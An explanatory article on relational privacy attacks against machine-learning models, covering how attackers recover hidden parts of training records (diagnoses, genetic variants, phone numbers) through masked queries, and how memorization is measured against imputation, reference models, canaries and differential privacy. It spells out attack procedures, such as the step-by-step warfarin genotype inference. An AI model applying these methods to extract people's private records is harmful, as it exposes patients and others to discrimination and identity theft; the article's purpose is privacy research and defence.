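# Recovering the hidden part of a training record by querying a model: relational privacy attacks

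## The attack and how its success is measured

A relational privacy attack recovers the missing part of a record in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker sends the model the part they already have and reads the rest from the output.

Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot for its staff by fine-tuning a general language model on its own patient notes. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, often private, dataset. An outsider gets access to the chatbot. She knows one patient's name, his age and that he has high blood pressure, and she asks what else his notes list. If the chatbot answers "osteoarthritis" and his notes do mention it, the attack appears to have worked. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) study nearly this case in *Fragments to Facts*, and name targeted sales, denial of insurance and identity theft as motives.

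Such attacks do not always work. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT, an early language model, on a large corpus of hospital records and then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it. Their simple probes extracted nothing meaningful. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) had more success with a simulated medical model and synthetic patient records. The attacker knew little more than a name, a birth date or the date of a visit. Plain prompting of the fine-tuned model scored 14 percent on a strict measure of extraction.

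### What the attacker holds

*Towards Differential Relational Privacy and its use in Question Answering* (Bombari, Achille and colleagues, 2022) represents a training record as a pair, z = (x, y), where x is the hidden part the attacker wants and y is everything she already has. In the paper's example, a list of names and phone numbers, the numbers in an area code may well be public, but the link between a number and a name is not, so the relation between x and y needs protecting.

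The attacker builds a masked query, an input made from y with x deleted, blanked out or replaced. She sends it to the model and turns the output into a guess at x. A tester who has the true records can then calculate the recovery rate, the share of guesses that are right.

An attacker may be able to use a chatbot's reply directly as the guess for the missing value. A classifier returns only a label, so the attacker has to infer the value from the model's outputs. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the attacker fills the gap with each possible value in turn, queries the model with each completed record, and compares the outputs. In one variant, the attacker chooses the value that makes the model most confident in the record's true label.

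Many earlier extraction attacks on language models fed in the exact opening words of a document and checked for a verbatim continuation. Rosenblatt and colleagues assume the attacker knows only 4 to 30 fragments of a record, such as "hypertension" and "beta blockers", in no particular order. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) calls the corresponding behaviour entity-level memorization, in which a prompt containing some of the names, numbers or other entities in a training record leads the model to output the rest.

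The attacker needs only black-box access, meaning that she can send inputs and see outputs but not the model's weights. What she sees depends on the interface. A public chatbot returns text, and a bare classifier returns a label. Some interfaces also return probabilities, which are far more useful because she can test a suspicion directly. The attack in *Fragments to Facts* reads the probability of "osteoarthritis" after a prompt containing the known fragments, so it can work even where the chatbot would never produce the word unasked.

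Other models return embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the model. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) use an image model to embed a background crop from a training photograph, find the labelled public images with the nearest embeddings, and use those neighbours' label to guess the object they cropped out. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict sensitive diagnoses from a health-record model's embeddings, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

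### Neighbouring attacks

In membership inference, the attacker instead holds a complete record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) formalize the attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* as a game in which a coin flip decides whether she gets a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. Her advantage is how often she answers "member" for training records minus how often she does so for fresh ones. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if every record in the data belongs to a patient with a certain disease. Yeom and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can infer missing attributes better for training records than for other people's records can infer membership too, but they had no proof of the converse.

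A reconstruction attack tries to recover a whole record. In Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, the attacker has the model's weights and every training record except one, and recovers the missing record. This attacker is unrealistic but useful as a worst case, because a defence that stops her also stops weaker attackers, including those who start with part of the record.

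In one common sense, model inversion recovers a typical member of a class, such as a face that a recognition model associates with a given person, rather than a particular photograph of that person, but Yeom and colleagues use the term for guessing a missing attribute. The meaning of "attribute inference" has also shifted. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for deducing someone's age, location or job from text they have written, which requires no training record.

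### Why the recovery rate alone proves little

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model on the coded hospital records from its training data. They prompted it with the start of a patient's record, after removing any code directly related to the sensitive condition, and flagged the patient if more than 30 percent of the model's continuations contained a sensitive diagnosis. For mental-health conditions, they flagged nobody when they prompted with age alone. They flagged 8 patients using the first 10 codes of the record, 11 using 20 codes, and 202 using 50 codes. About 72 percent of those 202 were flagged correctly.

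This pattern could reflect either a leak that grows with the attacker's knowledge or the kind of guesses a competent doctor would make. One patient whom the test flagged for HIV had a very low count of CD8 cells, a common finding in people with HIV. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, the model produced alcohol abuse in 31 percent of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues see no relevant cue in that prompt and mark the case for further checks, but falls are a weak sign of heavy drinking, so even this case is not clear evidence of a leak. In their example, a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with hypertension and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

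A link between known and hidden part that holds across the population is a correlation, and a model that had never processed the record would exploit it too. Memorization is what the model can reveal about a record only because the record was in its training data. Sometimes not even a correlation is necessary, because the hidden part is simply common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) make this point with Bayes' rule in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*:

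$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y)}$$

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name x has a high overall probability P(x), whatever the training text said. One remedy is to divide P(x | y), the probability of x after the opening y, by the average probability of x after other openings drawn at random from the training data. On the largest models tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that would have been classified as memorized by earlier methods failed this test. The test filters out phrases that are likely after almost any opening, but not those that are likely because of a general correlation with y. For example, cough and weight loss raise the probability of tuberculosis well above its average, whoever the patient is.

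An attacker who guesses correctly from correlations can still hurt people. Jayaraman and Evans argue that a model is a privacy risk if it helps an attacker learn about a population and so guess more accurately about individuals, whether or not those individuals were in the data. But a patient could not have avoided that risk by keeping their own note out of the training set.

### Recovery with the record and without it

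The clean way to separate the two is counterfactual: train with the record, train without it, and compare. Feldman (2019) gave the formal definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for models that predict a label from a complete input. Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, carried it over to inputs with the answer removed. For a masked query it reads

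$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(y_i) = x_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(y_i) = x_i]$$

Here A is the training procedure, S the training set, S∖i the same set without record i, and h(y_i) the guess that the trained model h yields from the known part. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different models. A score of 1 means models return the hidden part if and only if the record was in their training data. The score is 0 when every model guesses the hidden part correctly, and also when none does.

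The expected average of Feldman's original score over a training set equals the expected generalization gap, the margin by which a model does better on its training records than on fresh ones. A model with a large gap is overfitted. Overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, as Yeom and colleagues show, but it is not necessary. Masked queries call for particular caution because a model can show little overfitting on its ordinary task and still leak training data on masked inputs. Meehan and colleagues found that memorization in image models kept getting worse with longer training, although the standard quality checks showed no increase in overfitting.

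Exact scoring takes a lot of computation. To score 50 phrases, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small language model 50 times. Training many models on random subsets of the data takes less computation, because each model counts as "with" for some records and "without" for others. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that this method estimates the score essentially as accurately as true leave-one-out training. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the method to text, using 400 trained models. Nobody trains hundreds of versions of a large commercial system for this purpose, so most experiments use a substitute.

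One substitute keeps the same model and compares training records with held-out records, which come from the same population but were not used in training. The tester runs the same masked queries on both sets and subtracts the held-out recovery rate from the training recovery rate. Yeom and colleagues define an attacker's advantage as this difference, and Bombari and colleagues use it as a practical estimate of a quantity they define using information theory.

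The tester can also keep the records the same and train a second model, called a reference model, in the same way on data that lacks them. Meehan and colleagues split one image collection into disjoint sets and train a model on each. Pinto and colleagues remove all their test records from the training data at once, train one more model, and count an answer as memorized if only the original model returns it. Because one pair of models can differ by chance, they checked the result against 50 random training splits, with every test record in exactly 25 of them. For the simulated medical model in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, the model produced by exact unlearning can serve as the reference model, since exact unlearning removes the patients' records as if they had never been in the data. Extraction fell from 14 percent to 0 on the strict score, but only from 0.32 to 0.17 on a looser score that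 measures overlap with the true text, so about half of that overlap was available without the records.

Imputation guesses the hidden part of a record from the known part without using the attacked model. It uses general statistics to choose the most probable value of x given y, as survey researchers have done for decades to fill gaps in questionnaires. If the attack does no better than imputation, the attacker gained nothing from access to the model. If it does better, the model may have memorized the record, or it may have learned the population's correlations from more data than the imputer had. Yeom and colleagues prefer held-out records for this reason.

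### A worked example

Suppose the clinic's auditors send masked queries for 100 patients whose notes were in the fine-tuning data and recover the hidden diagnosis for 40. They do the same for 100 comparable patients whose notes the clinic left out, and recover 30. The estimated effect of training is 40 − 30 = 10 percentage points, a quarter of the raw success rate. The auditors cannot tell from this difference which ten patients are affected. The estimate is also imprecise with so few records. Its standard error is about 6.7 points, so a true difference of zero would not be surprising. With 2,500 patients in each group, the standard error drops to about 1.3 points.

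The same model can appear to leak more or less depending on how comparable the left-out patients are to the training patients. If the left-out patients come from a different ward, where the known facts reveal less about a diagnosis, the auditors might recover only 15 of their diagnoses and would attribute 25 points to training. If the left-out patients mostly have common conditions, the auditors might recover 38, and the leak would seem to shrink to 2 points.

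A validation set can be a misleading baseline, as Bombari and colleagues found with SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. With the digits deleted from the passages, their model gave the exact answer to 0.1 percent of the numerical training questions and 1.9 percent of the validation questions, so its measured memorization, the difference between the two, was −1.8 points. This happened because the validation questions had more acceptable answers, which made a guess more likely to count as right. A reference model can also mislead. If it was trained on less data, or on data from a different source, it will be worse at guessing by correlation, and the attacked model will seem to have memorized more than it did.

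### Canaries

Testers can also rid themselves of correlation by choosing the secret. A canary is a record that somebody marks or selects in order to test for leakage. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserts artificial sequences of a fixed format into the training data and then measures their exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

R is the set of all possible secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A random four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so exposure is about 13.3 bits if the true code ranks first and 1 bit if it ranks in the middle, which is its average position by chance. Population statistics don't help guess a random code, so consistently high exposure suggests that the model learned the codes in training.

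Even a top-ranked code may not appear when the model generates text, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in fine-tuning data, measures recovery separately. It also compares the results with a model fine-tuned without these planted codes, or canaries, to see what else they changed. Random codes are an imperfect test because they look nothing like a diagnosis in a doctor's note, and a model may learn the two differently. Pinto and colleagues instead use real training records as canaries. They picked about 5,400 answers at random, checked them by hand, and removed those still visible on the page or easy to infer from it, leaving 4,654.

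### Differential privacy

These measurements all come after training. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the training procedure itself, and it rests on the same comparison of data with and without one record. In the form that Jayaraman and Evans (2019) give in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, a procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set M of possible trained models,

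$$\Pr[A(D) \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in M] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, any model that training produces would have been almost as likely if one patient's note had been different. The privacy budget ε limits how much the likelihood can change, and δ, which is zero in the strict version, is a small probability that this limit fails. The likelihood can change by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. A small ε therefore also limits how much the record's presence in the training data can help a masked query, but it doesn't protect against guesses based on correlations. Small values are hard to use because the noise that protects the records also reduces accuracy. Developers often choose whatever ε keeps the model useful, and one early scheme for deep learning needed a budget that grew in proportion to the model's size and could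 reach the millions.

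## Guessing a hidden column in a table of personal records

In a table of personal records, each person is a row and each fact about them is a column. The attacker knows all but one entry in someone's row and tries to guess the missing one. Research on this problem began with *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studied a formula for choosing a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

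The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves them at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for a good part of the difference. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the dose as a weighted sum of a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medications and genetic variants. They used data from 2,644 patients in an international collection and set aside another 853. Researchers often publish such formulas while keeping the patient data private, so Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether an attacker could learn someone's genes from the formula alone.

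The attacker knows the dose a patient eventually settled on and the patient's age, race, height and weight or, in a stronger version, everything except the genes. She also has the formula, the typical size of its errors, and the frequency of each value in each column. Medical studies commonly publish all three.

### The attack step by step

Here the genetic variant is the hidden part x, and the dose and background facts are the known part y. The attacker proceeds as follows:

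1. She lists the values that x could take. VKORC1 has three: G/G, A/G and A/A.
2. She fills in one of them, which completes the row, and gets the model's predicted dose.
3. She works out how probable the patient's true dose is, given that prediction. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve, a prediction near the true dose gives a high probability and a distant one a low probability.
4. She multiplies this by the value's prior, which is its frequency in the population.
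5. She repeats this for the other values and picks the one with the largest product.

In symbols, where f is the model and the x_i are the candidate values:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x_i} \; P(x_i) \cdot P(\text{true outcome} \mid f(x_i, y))$$

If other columns are missing too, the attacker tries every combination of their values and adds up the products for each x_i. Fredrikson and colleagues show that this procedure makes the fewest mistakes on average when the columns are independent. Columns in real data rarely are, so Jayaraman and Evans recommend replacing the prior P(x_i) with P(x_i | y), the probability of the value given everything else she knows about the person.

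Suppose 80 percent of patients carry a common variant of a gene and 20 percent carry a rare one. The model gives the patient's true dose a probability of 0.3 with the common variant filled in and 0.9 with the rare one. Multiplying these by the variants' frequencies gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the attacker guesses the common variant, as she would have done without the model. The model's answers favour the rare variant by three to one, which is not enough to overcome the prior of four to one for the common variant. If she skipped step 4, she would choose the rare variant and be wrong in 57 percent of such cases (0.24 out of 0.42). Many columns have only a small effect on a model's output, so the output gives even weaker evidence about them.

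Her best single guess is unchanged, but the probability that this patient carries the rare variant has risen from 20 to 43 percent. If she wants to pick the few most likely carriers from a list of a thousand patients, this patient has moved well up the list. The model's answers are more likely to change her guess when the prior is closer to even. If the patient's other facts had already raised the rare variant's probability to 40 percent, the products would be 0.36 for the rare variant and 0.18 for the common one, and the model's answers would have changed her guess.

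### What the attack recovered

The results for the two genes differ much as the example suggests. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant is right for 36 percent of patients, and the attack raised this to about 58 percent. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained directly on the patient data to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the most common variant is right for 75 percent of patients, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model beat that. Both did slightly better than chance on a second measure that depends less on how common each variant is, so the known facts carried some information about the gene, but too little to outweigh the prior.

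Most of the 22-point gain for VKORC1 came from correlation. The attack was only 3 points less accurate on the patients Fredrikson and colleagues had set aside than on the training patients, so it would have gained roughly 19 of the 22 points against someone who never took part in the study. The 3-point gap is small, but on average a gap remained when the researchers repeated the split 100 times.

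Fredrikson and colleagues also tested formulas trained with differential privacy. With a privacy budget ε of 1, the attacker did only 5 points better than guessing on VKORC1, and no better on training patients than on others. At ε = 5 the training patients were again more exposed, and at ε = 20 the private formulas leaked almost as much as the ordinary one. The researchers then simulated clinical trials. For budgets up to 5, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed starting dose that doctors already used. A fixed dose reveals nothing about anybody's genes, so the formulas that protected patients' genes were worse than having no formula. This is probably because doctors and attackers rely on the same link between gene and dose, and the noise added for privacy obscured that link.

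### Why near neighbours defeat the attacker

An attacker can also guess the hidden value with a membership inference attack, by completing the row with each candidate value and keeping the version that looks most like a training record. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found that this mostly fails on classifiers, even those vulnerable to membership inference.

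The completed rows are nearly identical, so a membership attack has trouble telling them apart. Membership attacks succeed in ordinary tests because the outsiders in those tests are very different from every training record. Zhao and colleagues changed some columns of training records and measured how well an attacker could tell the altered copies from the originals. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outsider, where 0.5 is chance. On a table of people's check-ins at places, with 467 yes-or-no columns, one attack reached an AUC of 0.7 when they changed ten columns. When they changed one to three, it stayed close to 0.5, because the classifier responded to a record and its close neighbours in almost the same way.

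Zhao and colleagues define strong membership inference as the ability to tell a training record from a close neighbour. They prove that an attacker who can infer hidden attributes better for training records than for others must have this ability, provided the neighbours are about as plausible as the real records. An attacker who can perform ordinary membership inference does not necessarily have it.

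In their main experiment, they hid the 15 most informative columns of each record, which leaves 2^15 = 32,768 candidates per record if the columns are yes-or-no. They scored each attack by the difference in its success rate between training records and records outside the training set. No attack scored as high as one percentage point, even on heavily overfitted models. Hiding a single column made the task only slightly easier.

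The attackers did better under a looser standard, approximate attribute inference, which counts a guess as a success if it is close enough to the truth. For 15 yes-or-no columns, Zhao and colleagues required at least eight correct, which coin flips achieve half the time. The best attack met this standard 16 percentage points more often for training records than for records outside the training set. Overfitting helped the attack. On a table of shopping records, cutting the data from 200,000 records to 20,000 raised the gain from 2.6 to 11.8 points, while exact recovery stayed near zero. But an attacker who gets eight of fifteen purchases right has only a vague profile of the shopper and cannot tell which eight are right.

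These results are for classifiers, where the attacker knows the person's true label, such as a category of shopper. Earlier work by Yeom and colleagues had found much larger gains on regression models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of outcome the attacker knows, since an exact number lets her test candidate values more precisely than a category does. In the warfarin attack, that number was the patient's dose.

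### Attackers against an imputer

Zhao and colleagues counted only what training records reveal beyond other records. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much the model adds to imputation. They built two large tables and, for each, trained a small neural network on 50,000 records. Texas-100X holds 925,128 hospital stays, and its model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 holds records of 1,676,013 people from 2019 US census data, and its model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year.

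They first measured plain accuracy. For race in the census table, always guessing the most common value was right 78 percent of the time, and a neural network imputer was right 82 percent of the time. Two black-box attacks that ignored the prior were right 6 percent of the time. The best attack multiplied the model's confidence by the imputer's probability and was right 83 percent of the time, so nearly all its accuracy came from the imputer.

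Average accuracy can hide the danger to people with an uncommon value, such as the patient in the example who moved up the list. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 training records and counted how many of her 100 most confident picks were right. She looked for Hispanic patients in the Texas table (28 percent of records) and Asian people in the census table (6 percent). They also varied how many complete records from the same population she had to train an imputer. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over five runs.

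| What the attacker uses | Texas: 5,000 records | Texas: 500 | Texas: 50 | Census: 5,000 records | Census: 500 | Census: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Imputation and black-box access | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Imputation and white-box access | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

With black-box access but no imputer, the attacker got 28 percent on the Texas data and 5 percent on the census data, no better than picking at random. When she also had an imputer, black-box access added little if she had 5,000 records. It added more if she had fewer, though most of these gains were within the margin of error. The figures are noisy, and the imputer did worse with 500 census records than with 50.

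An attacker with white-box access can inspect the inside of the network. In an attack devised by Jayaraman and Evans, she starts with records whose hidden value she already knows and finds the ten neurons whose activity best tracks the value she is looking for. She then uses a weighted average of their activity to score new records. With 50 or 500 records of her own, this was far better than imputation. With 5,000 it was no better overall, but it picked out different people. In an average run on the Texas data, 76 patients were unlikely to be Hispanic according to imputation but had a very high neuron score. About 39 of them (51 percent) were Hispanic, compared with a base rate of 28 percent. The census data had about four such people per run, three of whom were Asian.

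The model seemed to have memorized the records of those 39 patients, so Jayaraman and Evans removed them from the training data and trained the model again. About 23 of the patients were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed. The attack's precision barely changed. The removal may have protected the 16 or so who were no longer exposed, but since new patients also became exposed, much of the change could be chance variation between training runs. For most of the 39, withholding their records would not have prevented the exposure.

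Differential privacy did not help either. With ε = 1, the Texas model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46 to 30 percent, while the census model's stayed at 86 percent. The white-box attack remained about as precise on both, and its census figures rose slightly. It worked about equally well on people outside the training data, with 49 percent correct for training patients and 48 percent for others in Texas, and 88 and 89 percent in the census. Differential privacy limits what a person's own record adds to the model, which here was almost nothing even without it. The same ε had suppressed the warfarin attack, but only by making the formula too inaccurate to use. The census model stayed accurate because it kept the correlations between columns, which the attacker also exploits.

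Jayaraman and Evans concluded that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything a well-informed imputer would miss. White-box attacks reveal more, but the extra information is what the model learned about the population in training.

### Attacks on vulnerable groups

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, dispute the part of this verdict about black-box attacks. They argue that averaging over all records hides groups on whom the attack works well, and that an attacker can find those groups without knowing anyone's hidden value.

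Their method relies on the model's confidence. Suppose the model predicts high or low income, and marital status is the hidden column. If married men in the training data have high incomes much more often than single men, the model will be more confident of "high income" for a given man when the attacker enters "married" than when she enters "single". Large gaps across a group mean that marital status and income are closely linked there, so she can trust her guesses about that group more. For each group, she plots the pairs of confidence scores, fits one line to the high-income records and another to the low-income ones, and measures the angle between the lines. She ranks groups with wider angles as more vulnerable. In a test on 51 groups of census records, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.9 with the groups' true vulnerability.

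The next attacks target only the most vulnerable groups. On Adult, an older census table of 45,222 people, a black-box attack on everyone guessed marital status correctly for 70 percent. Accuracy rose to 82 percent for the most exposed tenth when the attacker chose that group by occupation, and to 87 percent when the choice used occupation, type of work, race and sex together. An imputer trained on data from the same population and aimed at vulnerable groups in the same ways reached 82 and 78 percent, respectively. On the Texas table, the attack guessed sex correctly for every patient in the most exposed 1 percent, while the imputer was right for 78 percent.

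The Texas figures need some caution because Kabir and colleagues created the differences between groups themselves, by sampling records so that the link between the hidden column and the label ranged from none in one group to fairly strong in another. They did the same with Census19. The Adult result is better evidence about real data because they left that table as it was.

Kabir and colleagues also object to the imputer as a baseline, because an outsider would seldom have thousands of records that match the private training data. On the Adult dataset, when they gave the imputer a sample in which one marital status made up 10 or 20 percent of people instead of 52, it did worse than the black-box attacks, however large the sample. Jayaraman and Evans had also found that the model helps an attacker most when the attacker has few or unrepresentative records, so on this point the two studies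 mostly differ over which attacker is realistic.

The choice of hidden column probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Kabir and colleagues used one of the two attacks that had guessed race correctly for only 6 percent of people in the census table. It guessed marital status correctly for 63 percent of the records they sampled from the same table. Race has seven values in that table, one of which covers most people, whereas they had reduced marital status to two values. Because those two were about equally common, the guess depended on the model's answers.

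The 2025 results therefore overturn the claim that black-box access hardly matters, at least for a balanced column and a well-chosen group. They do not show that models memorize individual rows, because the attack works best where the hidden column and the label are most strongly correlated, and one person's record barely affects that correlation. The defence that Kabir and colleagues propose confirms this. It drops records until every group has the same correlation as the least exposed group. In the census data, this removed a third of the records and cut the difference in attack success between men and women from 12.5 points to 2.1, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Texas data, removing a few dozen exposed patients had no effect because it left the correlations in place.

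Other recent work uses imputation as a baseline. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which tests whether attackers can read sensitive attributes from a protected version of the data, argues that only the signal beyond population frequencies and ordinary imputation should count. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published summary statistics, avoids the problem by assigning the sensitive values at random, as canaries do, so its test cannot detect harm that comes through real correlations. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence that acts when the model answers a query, and tests it with an attack that reads only the predicted label. The defence aims to widen the range of hidden values consistent with each answer. Unlike differential privacy in training, it could in principle also protect people whose records the model never processed.

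### When many columns are missing

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows nearly the whole row. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker who knows much less can still tell that a partial record came from the training data. This attacker has white-box access and a sample of complete records from the same population.

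The attacker sets the unknown entries to zero and then adjusts them in the direction that lowers the model's error. If the known entries come from a training record, the completed record tends to look like ordinary data; otherwise, it tends to look unusual. She measures how unusual it is compared with real records of the same class. She then repeats the process on her own model, trained on other data, to learn how unusual the completed record would look if the original were not in the training data.

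With 40 percent of the features missing, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.6 on STL-10, a set of photographs, and on Epsilon, a table with 2,000 numerical columns. With 20 percent missing, it reached 0.64 to 0.74 on STL-10, depending on the measure of oddness. When the attacker accepted wrongly flagging one in ten records from outside the training set, she correctly identified between a quarter and a third of the training records. The attack was of little use when she knew less than half the features. It also weakened when she knew 90 percent, because adjusting the few remaining entries could no longer make a record look odd.

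Wang and colleagues compare training records with records outside the training data, so their result is evidence of memorization, unlike most results on hidden columns. However, it does not overturn the 2022 conclusion about those columns. The attacker learns that a partial record was in the data but not what the missing entries were, because the completed record is not meant to match the original.

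Wang and colleagues also simulate an attack on a hospital model trained only on diabetic patients. The attacker knows the race, age and sex of a woman, Alice, which are three of the ten columns, and tries to find out whether she is in the data and so has diabetes. The attack's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.65. Even a correct answer would not establish whether Alice is in the data, because the attack tests only whether any patient in the training data has that combination of race, age and sex.

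## Relational privacy and its test on question answering

Most of what attackers learned from the tables came from links between columns that hold across the population. Some records contain no such links. For example, a person's name reveals almost nothing about their phone number, so a model that reliably returns the right numbers for names must have learned the pairs from records containing both. Bombari and colleagues built their theory around records like this. They use the term relational privacy for protecting the pairing while letting a model learn everything else, such as the usual format of a phone number.

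They chose this narrow aim because a blanket limit on memorization greatly reduces accuracy. A question-answering model has to handle many kinds of question, most of them with only a few training examples, so it must retain something from each example to do well.

Tests for copied text can also miss a leaked pairing. In an example from Satvaty and colleagues, the training data contain a sentence giving John Smith's phone number, and the model later writes a different sentence about calling John Smith that includes the same number. The two sentences share little wording, but the second still reveals the private number.

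### Measuring what the model reveals

Bombari and colleagues measure leaks with information theory. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the hidden part: one bit for a fair coin, about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000 equally likely phone numbers. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which knowing y reduces that uncertainty, and I(X; Y | W) is the same amount for someone who already has W, the weights of the trained model. They define what the model reveals about x to someone who knows y as

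$$\mathrm{mem}_W(X \mid Y) = \sup_R\, I(R(W,Y); X) - I(X;Y)$$

R is any procedure that turns the model and the known part into a guess, and the supremum is taken over all such procedures. The subtraction removes what an attacker could work out from y alone. For example, a name may suggest a country, which fixes the first digits of the phone number. No procedure can extract more information than its inputs contain, and an attacker could always keep the inputs unchanged, so the best procedure obtains exactly I(W, Y; X). Subtracting I(X; Y) leaves I(W; X | Y), the information that the weights contain about x once y is known.

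The subtracted term serves the same purpose as the imputer in the attacks on tables, but it is based on perfect knowledge of the population's statistics. A model that only teaches an attacker a correlation, as in the white-box attack on the hospital table, therefore reveals nothing under this definition. The definition also assumes that the attacker has all the weights, so it sets an upper limit on what she could learn with black-box access.

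### Marginal and relational memorization

The attacker can use the two sources of information one after the other, first the model and then y. The chain rule for mutual information expresses this as I(W, Y; X) = I(W; X) + I(X; Y | W). Subtracting I(X; Y) from both sides gives

$$I(W;X \mid Y) = \underbrace{I(W;X)}_{\text{marginal}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y \mid W) - I(X;Y)}_{\text{relational}}$$

Marginal memorization is what the model reveals about x to someone who knows nothing about y. Relational memorization is how much stronger the link between x and y is for someone who has the model than for someone who does not.

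Bombari and colleagues define the relational term this way, but in their constraints on training they write it as I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | W) and require it to be at most zero. Taken literally, that would require the model to strengthen the link between X and Y or leave it unchanged. The chain rule shows that the order in the definition is correct, and their proofs also use that order. The slip is easy to make because textbooks disagree about the sign of the underlying quantity, the interaction information.

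Three small cases show how the terms behave. Let x and y each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model store one bit.

| Known part y | What the model stores | Marginal | Relational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of x | Whether x and y differ (x XOR y) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent of x | A copy of x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A copy of x | A copy of x | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A model that stores only whether the bits x and y differ doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know y. If she knows that y is 1 and learns from the model that the bits differ, she can conclude that x is 0. If the model stores x itself, she can recover x without knowing y. If y is a copy of x, an attacker who knows y already knows x before she queries the model. In that case the marginal term is still one bit, but the relational term is −1 and cancels it.

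A model that holds many complete records has both kinds of memorization. Suppose its weights contain a shuffled list of 1,000 people and their seven-digit phone numbers, and an attacker wants the number of one person on the list. The attacker starts with 10 million possibilities, or 23.3 bits of uncertainty. The numbers on the list, without the names, narrow this to 1,000 possibilities, a gain of 13.3 bits that is all marginal. Looking up the name removes the remaining 10 bits, which are relational. If everyone already knew which 1,000 numbers were in use, the marginal term would be zero and the model would reveal only which number belongs to which person.

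### Factorized models

Bombari and colleagues then look for a property of the training procedure that rules out relational memorization. They call a model factorized if the probability that training produces the weights w, given the two parts of a record, splits into one factor for each part:

$$p(w \mid x,y) = r(w,x)\, s(w,y)$$

They adapt a theorem that Renner and Maurer published in 2002 to show that the relational term is at most zero for every joint distribution of x and y if and only if the model is factorized. A model that stores a copy of x is factorized, with s equal to 1, but the XOR model is not. It always stores 0 when the two bits are equal, so for w = 0, r and s must each be nonzero at both values of their bit. Their product would then also be above zero when the bits differ, but the model never stores 0 in that case.

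A conversation between two people makes this more intuitive. Alice knows x, Bob knows y, and they take turns sending messages, each using only their own information and the messages so far. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) points out that the transcript never has negative interaction information with x and y, so its relational term is never positive. An eavesdropper may learn x, y or both from the transcript, but will not find them more closely linked than before.

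A model can satisfy factorization and still leak private data. For example, a training procedure could copy a file of names and numbers into the weights in its original order. Each name in the copy depends only on the name in that record, and each number only on the number in that record, so the probability factorizes as the definition requires. But an attacker who knows someone's place in the file can read off their number, and this leak is entirely in the marginal term. Ordinary training shuffles the records, which rules out this extreme case, but a low relational term protects people only if the marginal term is also low.

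Differential relational privacy (DrP) tolerates a small departure from factorization. A training algorithm is ε-DrP if there is a factorized model whose distribution p̂ satisfies, for all weights w,

$$p(w \mid x,y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \hat{p}(w \mid x,y)$$

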